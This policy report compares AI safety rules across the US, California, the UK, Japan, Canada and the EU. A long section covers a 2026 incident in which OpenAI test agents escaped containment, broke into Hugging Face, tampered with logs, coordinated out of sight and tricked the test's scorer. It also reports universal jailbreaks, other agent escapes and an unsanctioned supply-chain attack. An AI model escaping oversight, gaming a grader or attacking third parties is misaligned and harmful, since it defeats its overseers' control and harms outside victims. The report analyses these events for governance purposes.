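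Critics reply that safety rules can help the United States compete. Republican Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said that innovation and guardrails are "both necessary to stay ahead of our adversaries", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. A serious accident could destroy public support for AI, and a company with poor security could lose its model to a foreign intelligence service. Newsom objects for a different reason, saying that letting companies police themselves lets "the fox guard the henhouse".

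The competition argument is strongest against rules that could delay many releases, and much weaker against the state laws now in force. Publishing a safety framework or reporting an incident within 15 days does not stop a company from training its next model. Even a compulsory 30-day review would take only about a quarter of the time it takes horizons to double, although repeated extensions could lengthen the delay. Chinese companies also face AI rules, and usually need government approval before launching a public chatbot.

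The argument about different state laws is stronger, because a company may have to file similar reports in several formats and follow conflicting definitions. But the three frontier laws are fairly similar. Congress could set one reporting format and still let states require faster reports or more audits.

### Do the rules cover the capability?

No federal rule requires a company to have a frontier model tested, however capable the model is. The June order deals with models that companies plan to share with outside partners, so a company could use a stronger model for its own research and never offer it to CAISI.

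State laws cover more of this internal work. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, according to the California Legislature. The EU's AI Act contains no duty this clear for models still in testing, and China's rules largely exempt internal use.

The trigger still leaves gaps. Its threshold of $10^{26}$ operations is ten times the EU's and, like the EU's, excludes computation during use. A company with billions of dollars in investment but little revenue could train a frontier model and avoid the heaviest duties. Using revenue is a reasonable way to spare small businesses, but it is a weak indicator of how dangerous a model is.

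### Can the authorities see it?

Federal testers can use classified information about weapons and cyberattacks that state officials and most private auditors do not have. This could make their tests better than anyone else's, but they need the developer's permission to test a model. CAISI already works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the arrangement produces information as long as companies cooperate.

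California is entitled to information, but much of it comes from the companies' own assessments. A confidential summary for the state could understate a company's progress, as Anthropic's public risk report did in August, and officials would struggle to notice without access to the underlying data.

SB 53 also requires incident reports mostly for cases involving death, injury or an actual catastrophe. An agent could break into another company's systems without meeting that standard. CalMatters reports that the November recommendations would require more reports and shorten the deadline for critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. These changes would help the state warn other possible victims, but only if the company itself had noticed the incident.

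### Can the authorities act?

No federal agency has specific authority to block a model's release on the grounds that it poses a catastrophic risk. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and Reuters reported in September that the FTC was investigating several AI companies. Such an investigation can lead to penalties for misconduct, but it is a slow way to respond to an AI agent that is attacking computers.

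State attorneys general can seek penalties under the frontier laws. California's maximum of $1 million is small for the companies concerned. It is 0.005% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $20 billion, while the EU's maximum is 3%. A company could be penalized for each of several violations, and a state can also use its general laws, as California did in November when it sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. But California cannot yet order a company to shut down a dangerous model.

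### Can the rules be revised in time?

Executive orders let federal policy change quickly, but companies and officials cannot rely on them lasting. In October 2023, President Joe Biden ordered developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations to share safety test results with the government. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Congress could pass lasting rules, but it had not done so by early December 2026.

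SB 53 requires the state's technology department to recommend updates to the law every year in light of new technology and international standards, according to the Governor of California (2025). These recommendations take effect only if the legislature enacts them.

Wiblin points out that California's experts needed only about two months to prepare the November plan, but a law that the legislature passes in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. That is more than 13 months after the recommendations, and horizons would grow about tenfold in that time if they doubled every four months. An urgent law could take effect as soon as the governor signed it, but would need two-thirds of both houses. Democrats hold that many seats, but they could lose only a few votes from members who oppose the strictest rules. A law passed in a special session would need only a simple majority, but would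 take effect about three months after the session ended.

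## The United Kingdom, Japan and Canada: government testing and light regulation

The UK, Japan and Canada each have a government institute that studies AI safety, but unlike the EU, none of them has imposed duties backed by fines on frontier model developers. The UK has concentrated on testing, Japan passed an AI law without penalties in 2025, and Canada's main AI bill lapsed in January of that year.

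All three countries depend largely on models from abroad. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. The Canadian developer Cohere trains general-purpose models, but with less computation than California's threshold of $10^{26}$ operations, according to estimates cited by Schwab and colleagues. Of the 20 jurisdictions they mapped, only the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models.

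### What the AI Security Institute does

The UK government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. According to *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, its scientists study whether AI could help people make chemical or biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or undermine human control. They do not rule on free speech or decide what counts as bias.

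AISI mainly tests models that are likely to match or surpass the best existing ones. It calls itself the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security, and it argues that a state evaluator can draw on national security expertise that private testers lack.

The institute gets models before release through voluntary agreements with developers. In late 2024, it tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 jointly with its American counterpart, and it has since made or extended agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Developers benefit because the institute's specialists look for weaknesses that a company can fix before launch. But no law requires a company to take part or to delay a release because of what the institute finds.

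### What its tests have added

Unlike a developer that tests only its own models, the institute can compare companies. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of tests. The institute's testers found a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, for every system they examined. The time needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

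Protection still varied widely between companies. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the institute concluded that the difference usually came from how much effort a company had put into its defences. This suggests that the weaker companies could do better with existing methods, which is useful evidence for a government deciding whether to set a minimum standard.

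In 2026 the institute also measured how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones in cyber skills. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Restrictions on a closed model may therefore keep a given level of skill away from attackers for only about half a year.

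In November 2025, the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and two newer models then exceeded that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). The institute said it could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. A regulator that had scheduled its reviews around the November estimate would have fallen behind within months.

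The evidence on biology is harder to interpret. Transformer reports that, in the institute's tests, non-experts with an AI model were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. The American trial with 153 novices found no significant difference in how many completed such work in a laboratory. Both results could be right, since writing a feasible plan is easier than carrying it out. However, the institute also says that, in its internal studies, novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. Outsiders cannot assess these studies as easily as a published trial.

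The institute recorded 19 cases of agents acting against real people in ten runs of its cyber tests, according to Schwab and colleagues. It published an account of the incident and later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an unsanctioned attack through the software supply chain. The institute was more open than many companies have been, but the incident showed that a government laboratory can lose control of a test.

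On 12 October 2026, the institute published guidance on the technical practices it considers most urgent for frontier developers. The guidance addresses gaps that appear while companies train and evaluate models, according to *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026). The institute plans to develop these practices with industry, but companies are not required to follow them.

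### The dispute over Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without first giving the institute access. This was the first time the institute had missed the chance to test an Anthropic model before release, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cites the Financial Times. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed in a letter to a parliamentary committee that it did not have access. Anthropic had said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. OpenAI, which released GPT-6 Astra at about the same time, had let the institute test it before release.

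Later that month, Politico reported that the US Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. An American official told Politico that the White House wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models. This concern is reasonable for models that can break into networks, but the UK uses much of the same software, and a delay gives it less time to protect itself.

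On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that Washington had dropped the request. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Better evidence came the next day, when AI minister Kanishka Narayan confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name all the models, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was among them.

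The disruption lasted at most about six weeks, and the institute still tested some leading models during it. But the episode showed that the institute's access depends on another government as well as the companies. Asked whether the access would last, Narayan said that a country using someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express.

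### The law that Labour promised

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies that build the most powerful models, according to LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). The new government first planned a narrow bill requiring companies to submit their models to the institute for testing. Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare* reports that the government postponed the bill to stay in line with the Trump administration and avoid discouraging investment. Kyle then proposed a broader law that would also cover copyright. Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* criticises the government for having published neither a bill nor a consultation by March 2026.

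The UK's close relationship with the US government did not protect the institute's access. The original bill might not have secured access to Mythos 5.1 either. Parliament can make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK, but Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 outside the United States. A British law would have more influence over a model such as GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI would lose British customers if it refused to comply.

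In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Currently, separate regulators for areas such as data protection, medicines and finance apply their own laws to AI. A single regulator could deal with faults that fall under more than one of them, but it would have to compete with the institute for scarce specialists.

The LabourList article proposes making the institute the regulator. That would give legal power to a body that already has the expertise, but it could also make companies more guarded. They may be willing to show the institute their models' weaknesses partly because it cannot fine them.

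Labour MP Alex Sobel went further with a private member's bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* explains that the bill defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage national security by overcoming or sidelining the authorities. This definition avoids an arbitrary computing threshold, but officials would need to show that a system had this ability before the system used it, and current tests are not reliable enough for that. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the government did not back the bill and that such bills rarely become law.

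### The UK government's position in December 2026

The government's tone changed in October, when Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, replied that his plans included no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers, according to IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*.

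In a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham published on 30 November, the institute wrote that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though this remained "highly uncertain" (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). The institute also acknowledged that shortages of computing power or training data could slow progress, and that many of its figures came from the developers, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia (2026).

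Burnham responded by calling for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during the UK's presidency of the G20 in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* lists four aims: keeping AI under human control, making developers open about risks and incidents, letting independent experts check their work, and ensuring that AI benefits the public. He will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI. The Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, improving cyber defences and protecting public services such as schools and hospitals.

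The main legislation he promised, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, would require essential services, such as energy and health, to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. It would also extend cybersecurity rules to data centres and IT providers. In October, Narayan had also promised amendments on reporting AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Polo warned that the amendments might apply only to operators of essential services. If so, the victim of an attack by an escaped AI agent would have to report it, but the company that lost control of the agent might not.

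### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, three months after the Cabinet submitted it, and it took full effect on 1 September. Its main purpose is to encourage AI research and use. It created a headquarters of all the ministers, led by the prime minister, and required the government to write a national plan, which the Cabinet adopted that December.

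Under Article 16, the government collects information about AI, analyses cases in which improper use has violated people's rights and gives companies guidance or advice. Article 7 requires businesses to cooperate with government measures, but the Act has no fines for those that refuse. Other laws, such as those on copyright and personal data, still carry penalties.

In January 2026, Japan's Cabinet Office asked X to stop its Grok chatbot from making sexual images of people without their consent, and began an inquiry. The Act was written for cases like this, but this one is a poor test of whether a request is enough, because X was already restricting the feature under pressure from several governments, some of which could impose fines.

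Japan set up its own AI Safety Institute in February 2024. It publishes guides to evaluating models and having testers attack them, and works with its counterparts abroad. Like the British institute, it cannot order a company to hand over a model.

### Canada after its AI bill

Canada tried to legislate early. In June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of a larger bill, C-27. Companies responsible for "high-impact" systems would have had to assess and reduce the risks. The maximum fine for the most serious offences would have been C$25 million or 5% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever was higher.

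The bill left the definition of high-impact systems to later regulations, and critics objected that Parliament would be approving rules it could not see. In late 2023, the minister proposed amendments to add general-purpose AI. A House of Commons committee was still studying the bill on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign and Parliament was prorogued, which ended all government bills that had not passed, including this one.

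No equivalent law replaced it, so Canada relied on existing law, such as its privacy rules, and on a voluntary code for generative AI from September 2023. Evan Solomon, who became the country's first AI minister in May 2025, said the government would put less emphasis on regulation and more on the economic benefits of AI.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 with a budget of C$50 million over five years. It funds academic research through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, and runs government projects through the National Research Council. This work can improve the methods testers everywhere use, but it does not give Canada routine access to frontier models.

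### The case for staying light

The best argument for light regulation in these countries is that they have little influence over frontier development. According to Schwab and colleagues, Anton Leicht thinks attempts by such countries to constrain it were always marginal and have become counterproductive. He thinks these countries can achieve more by regulating how people and companies use AI at home. A hospital or bank cannot easily move abroad to avoid the rules, whereas an American developer can keep a model off the British market.

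These countries might also benefit from EU rules without copying them. The safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply mostly to the model itself, so a company that strengthens a model for Europe may sell the same model elsewhere. The opposing view is that much of the EU's regime concerns documents, and a company can sell one model everywhere while giving detailed risk assessments only to the Europeans. Both may be true, in which case the UK, Japan and Canada would get safer products but less of the evidence that they are safe.

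The UK's record offers some support for waiting to legislate. Its institute produced useful evidence without a law, and companies kept giving it models for almost three years. A testing law written in 2024 might also have specified tests that newer models soon made useless.

But waiting has drawbacks too. The six-week dispute showed that cooperation can stop when a model is especially sensitive. It is also hard to tell whether the UK's delay attracted investment, since companies' investment decisions also depend on electricity, skilled workers and market size. The public does not seem to be demanding light regulation either. In a survey cited by Mediafax, 88% of respondents in Britain wanted the government to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a serious risk.

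The evidence supports keeping detailed technical requirements out of statutes, but it is a much weaker argument against basic duties that do not depend on a particular test, such as reporting serious incidents or letting the institute examine models on sale in the UK.

### Do the rules cover the capability?

The UK's AI Security Institute studies dangerous capabilities that no British AI law mentions. Japan's AI Act covers AI in general, including research, but sets no specific duties for frontier models. Canada's bill to regulate high-impact AI systems failed, and the country's voluntary code applies only to companies that sign it.

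Existing laws mostly apply after someone has misused AI or caused harm, as is common elsewhere. In the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, prohibitions concerned how people use a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do.

### Can the authorities see it?

The UK's institute probably sees more than any other body in the three countries. However, it told Burnham that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release and may never release some of them, and it can examine these models only if the company agrees. Japan's government can ask companies for information, and well-known companies have some reason to answer, but the government cannot fine those that refuse.

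After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account months earlier but had not told the police. Solomon summoned the company's representatives to Ottawa. No Canadian AI law required OpenAI to report the account, and a report might not have prevented the attack.

### Can they act?

The UK's institute can advise a developer not to release a model but cannot block the release. Narayan urged companies not to release systems whose risks they could not control, but this was not an order. The government has also rejected an emergency "kill switch", according to Mondaq.

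Japan can give advice and apply public pressure. That may persuade a company to remove an embarrassing product feature, which it can do quickly, but is less likely to work when complying would mean losing its lead over competitors. Canada can enforce its privacy and criminal laws, but it has no specific power to restrict a dangerous frontier model.

### Can the rules be revised in time?

All three governments can change their guidance quickly because it isn't binding. The UK's institute can publish new recommendations within weeks, and Japan's Cabinet can revise its national plan without a parliamentary vote. Binding rules have taken much longer. More than two years after Labour's manifesto, the UK had no frontier AI bill, and Canada spent two and a half years on an AI bill that never became law. Japan passed its Act in three months, but the Act had no penalties, so companies had much less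 to oppose.

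## The attack on Hugging Face by AI agents in July 2026: what the rules could do

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets. This is a hard case for most AI rules because OpenAI had never released the model mainly responsible and the agents did little damage.

### From the attack to the reports

OpenAI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. It had reduced their usual safeguards and meant to keep them off the internet. The agents got online anyway, compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and entered Hugging Face's systems, as OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents appear to have been looking for the answers to the test.

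Hugging Face later traced about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The attack on the company's own systems lasted roughly two and a half days, from 11 to 13 July. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed related to such tests.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system. On 20 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face after an internal investigation and learned that its own agents were probably responsible, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). OpenAI told the public the next day.

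Two reports followed on 26 August. In its technical report, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that earlier signals could have triggered an earlier response. The other report came from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. According to a summary of its findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents used a message board that OpenAI had not approved and worked together for days to trick the program that scored the test.

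### Who had to report, and by when

Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI did, so a mandatory report from OpenAI could not have warned the victim. It could still have alerted other companies and the authorities. We calculated the deadlines below assuming that the reporting period began on 20 July, when OpenAI identified its agents.

| Rules | Deadline for a report | Did the duty apply? |
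|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 25 July, for a serious cybersecurity breach | Disputed, because the main model was still internal |
| California's SB 53 | 4 August, or 21 July if the danger was imminent | Unclear, because nobody was hurt |
| New York's RAISE Act | 23 July | No, because it takes effect in January 2027 |
| G7 Hiroshima framework | None | No duty to report incidents |

OpenAI seems to have met the European deadline. On 31 July, Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them of their incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. For OpenAI, that would have been by 21 July, about a day after it identified its agents. However, a regulator could argue that the deadline should be counted from an earlier date if OpenAI had overlooked clear warning signs.

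The Commission could not yet compel OpenAI to tell it more, because its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, 20 days after the attack ended. It sent its first binding requests to AI companies later that month. Constantin reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. That is the right question, but earlier powers would have helped only if the Commission had used them to ask about testing in advance, since it could not have stopped an attack it did not know about.

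### Europe's exemption for testing before release

The AI Act excludes research models from its definition of a general-purpose model, and Article 2(8) separately exempts research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack therefore probably fell outside the reporting duty. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI did have to report it, but that companies might not have to report future incidents.

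Whether OpenAI had a duty to report may depend on which models took part. The main one was for internal use only, but the OECD's database of AI incidents also lists GPT-5.6 Sol (OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026)). The entry is AI-generated and does not represent the OECD's official view, but CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* also describes two models, only one of them unreleased. OpenAI could therefore have had a duty to report because of the released model, even if the exemption covered the other. A company whose escaped agents all ran on an unreleased model would have a stronger case for not reporting.

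Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may apply even to a model that a company keeps internal. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, says that the duties should not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and people's rights are unaffected. This suggests that an internal model that helps run a public product could be covered. However, recitals guide courts but do not create duties by themselves, and a model under test may not support any product yet.

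Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. OpenAI had planned to keep its test inside one, so although the agents reached the real world, a court would have to stretch the definition to cover the accident.

Even if the Act covers the model, the incident must also count as serious. According to DLA Piper (2025), the Act defines serious incidents to include death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. The attack on Hugging Face does not clearly fit any of these. Harm to property is perhaps the closest, although the agents opened only a few datasets. The Code of Practice is clearer because it sets a deadline specifically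 for serious cybersecurity breaches.

The unclear threshold also matters in two other incidents. In May, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a repository of software packages. A Commission spokesperson said the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

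The other incident involved DseWiki, a German website for software developers. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used it as a noticeboard. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) reports that four outside researchers attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents. OpenAI did file a report about this incident. However, The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that nobody has explained which obligation OpenAI was meeting, and that an agent that misbehaves without measurable harm has no obvious reporting deadline.

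In November, Virkkunen said that OpenAI and Anthropic had filed the reports the law required. OpenAI may have reported the RubyGems incident after September, or the Commission may have decided that OpenAI did not have to report it. If the Commission decided that, the AI Office has no right to a formal report on some of the near misses it most needs to understand.

### Whether SB 53 covered the attack

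California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a frontier model, whether or not they have released it. OpenAI described the main model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it probably exceeded the law's computing threshold. OpenAI would not have been exempt from the duty to report just because the attack happened during an internal test.

It is harder to say whether the attack was a "critical safety incident". The law lists four kinds, and three require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which rules out this attack. The fourth covers a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

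OpenAI's agents might meet much of that description. Greenblatt reports that they tried to tamper with logs, and the test was meant to measure hacking skill, not willingness to deceive OpenAI. But lawyers could disagree about whether tricking a test's scorer counts as evading the developer's controls, and whether the attack showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. LawAI, an AI law research group, says it is "far from clear" whether the attack triggered the reporting laws of California, New York or Illinois.

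California eventually relied on older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law. He wants a court to order the company to change its practices and to impose penalties of up to $2,500 per violation on each of two OpenAI entities. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total at most $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. The court could count many more violations, but the order would probably matter more than the penalties. OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The court has not yet tested the state's allegations.

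Bonta also has authority that most regulators lack. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it signed a binding agreement with his office that required security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The agreement covers only OpenAI, so it would not help with a similar incident at Google or Anthropic.

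### Federal and state inquiries

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers by September. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so the attack did not prompt the inquiry but may have given investigators more to examine. The FTC can demand documents, but to penalise OpenAI it would have to connect weak security to an unfair or deceptive business practice.

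In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the attack. A Senate inquiry can bring out evidence for new legislation, but it cannot fine a company or order it to change its tests.

Fifteen states demanded more transparency from OpenAI and told it to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI "released" the experimental model, but OpenAI says it never did. In Europe, a company's legal duties could depend on whether it released the model.

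On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's statement, two members of Congress, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, responded by introducing the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would let federal officials intervene in an emergency, according to UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026). These powers would not have stopped this attack, which ended a week before anyone at OpenAI knew the company was responsible, but they might have helped if the agents had kept attacking after OpenAI identified them.

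### What the Hiroshima framework and UK testing could have added

OpenAI's 2025 filing under the G7's Hiroshima framework listed monitoring among the precautions for its most sensitive tests. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. The OECD could ask OpenAI to explain the difference, since the OECD may remove companies from its public list if they act contrary to their reports. That would put some pressure on OpenAI, but only after the attack. A more specific filing might have helped earlier if an outside expert had used it to spot a weakness in the test environment.

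Government testers could have looked for such weaknesses directly. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how American testers found two unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. When they combined these with an attack that hijacked the agent, they succeeded about half the time. A similar team might have found a way out of OpenAI's test environment before the agents did. But OpenAI's agreements with the American and British institutes are voluntary, and its examples concerned its products and their safeguards, not its internal test environments. The UK's AI Security Institute would have needed OpenAI's invitation to examine those.

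### How Chinese rules might treat a similar attack

No comparable attack by a Chinese developer's agents is publicly known, so the following case is hypothetical. If a Beijing company's agents broke into a Shanghai data platform during an internal test, China's rules on generative AI would probably not apply to the test.

Its cybersecurity rules could apply to both the platform and the developer. If the incident was serious enough, the platform would have to report it within four hours. The developer could also have to report it if the agents had compromised the developer's network, as they did at OpenAI. But a break-in that exposed only five datasets might not be serious enough to report.

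The authorities could punish the developer for the intrusion, but they might have to prove who was at fault. Zhang Ying's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, notes that a person who did what OpenAI's agents did would face several criminal charges. But an agent cannot be a defendant, and its developer may not have intended the attack. Zhang advises Chinese companies to monitor and isolate models during training and testing now, because she expects regulators to extend legal duties to those stages.

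### What authorities learned, and how

Nearly everything the public knows about the attack comes from Hugging Face, OpenAI and the investigators OpenAI invited. OpenAI defined the period they could examine, 7 to 13 July. Three investigators spent a total of six days at its offices, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They state that, apart from the exceptions they note, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their work is much better evidence than an unchecked company statement, but it could not show whether similar behaviour had been common in earlier months.

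METR has since called for deeper investigations in which independent researchers could run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for earlier cases, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Aviation authorities already investigate serious accidents independently, but no AI regulator is known to have investigated the attack on Hugging Face in this way.

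Investigators with legal powers have already learned more than OpenAI had told the public. By the time California sued, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but according to the complaint it had told the attorney general's office of more than 80. The figure does not mean 80 successful attacks, and the state has not published details of each incident. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. OpenAI may have given the figure without a subpoena, but the office could have issued one. In Brussels, the AI Office also had to go beyond voluntary documents and send formal requests.

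### Does internal use need its own rules?

OpenAI's technical report contains some of the best evidence for regulating models inside companies. In it, OpenAI concludes that the guardrails on its public products would have recognised the attack as unsafe. Hugging Face therefore had less protection from OpenAI's experiments than the public has from its products, and a law that applies only when a company releases a model would not correct that.

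Supporters of new rules disagree about what the rules should require. Representative Greg Casar wants mandatory independent testing and disclosure of security incidents, according to Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wants companies to publish records of what engineers asked agents to do and what the agents did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Such records would have helped his company understand the attack, but they could also teach attackers new methods.

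The lawmakers who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws asked the companies to act first by jointly negotiating an independently verified agreement. In an open letter quoted in KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), they said AI would probably advance faster than governments could respond. They did not see the agreement as a substitute for legislation.

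The opposing view is that existing law is enough. With his suit, Bonta is trying to show that a state can hold an AI company responsible without a special statute, and Hugging Face could also seek compensation. Relying on existing law spares regulators from writing technical rules for experiments that may change within months. Existing law also applies to small companies whose agents attack someone, while frontier laws usually cover only the largest developers. Matt Suiche, an engineer at the security company Tolmo, told Geo News that agents using older, widely available models could already carry out similar breaches.

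But existing law is hard to apply to accidents of this kind. The main American computer-crime statute punishes intentional access without authorisation, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to enter Hugging Face. Civil liability does not always require intent, but the EU's new product liability rules compensate individuals rather than companies, and cover only products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares that a manufacturer can also argue that it lost control of a product against its will. He asked whether that argument should be enough, or whether regulators should examine what the company did to prevent the loss of control.

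Liability also depends on the harm that occurred. The agents opened a few datasets, so the damages may be small, although the same containment failure could have affected a hospital. A company that pays only for the harm it causes has too little reason to prevent another near miss.

This is a stronger argument for a narrow duty on internal testing than for government approval of every experiment. Such a duty could require developers to isolate dangerous tests, monitor them and report every escape to an authority, even if no one is harmed. Tim Laseter of the University of Virginia's Darden School warns that badly designed rules could discourage companies from disclosing incidents voluntarily. The Commission has tried to reduce that risk by stating in its reporting template that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting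 under the EU AI Act*.

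## How the jurisdictions compare

Regulators in Brussels, Sacramento and London learned of the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, but they had very different powers to deal with it. The table shows where each jurisdiction stood on the four questions in early December. France, Germany and Italy are included under the EU.

| | Do the rules cover the capability? | Can the authority see it? | Can it act? | Can the rules be revised in time? |
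|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Models on the market, with extra duties usually above $10^{25}$ training operations; coverage of models in testing is disputed | Can demand documents and receives incident reports, but has few staff to check them | Can restrict or withdraw a model and fine up to 3% of turnover; had not yet done so | Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but has not |
| China | Public services; guidance on dangerous capabilities is mostly voluntary, and internal use is largely exempt | Companies file before launch, mainly about content | Can block or suspend a public service; cannot recall an open model | New guidance every year; some binding rules within seven months |
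| G7 reporting framework | Whatever a company chooses to describe | Sees only answers that nobody verifies | Can remove a company from a list | New questionnaire after almost 16 months |
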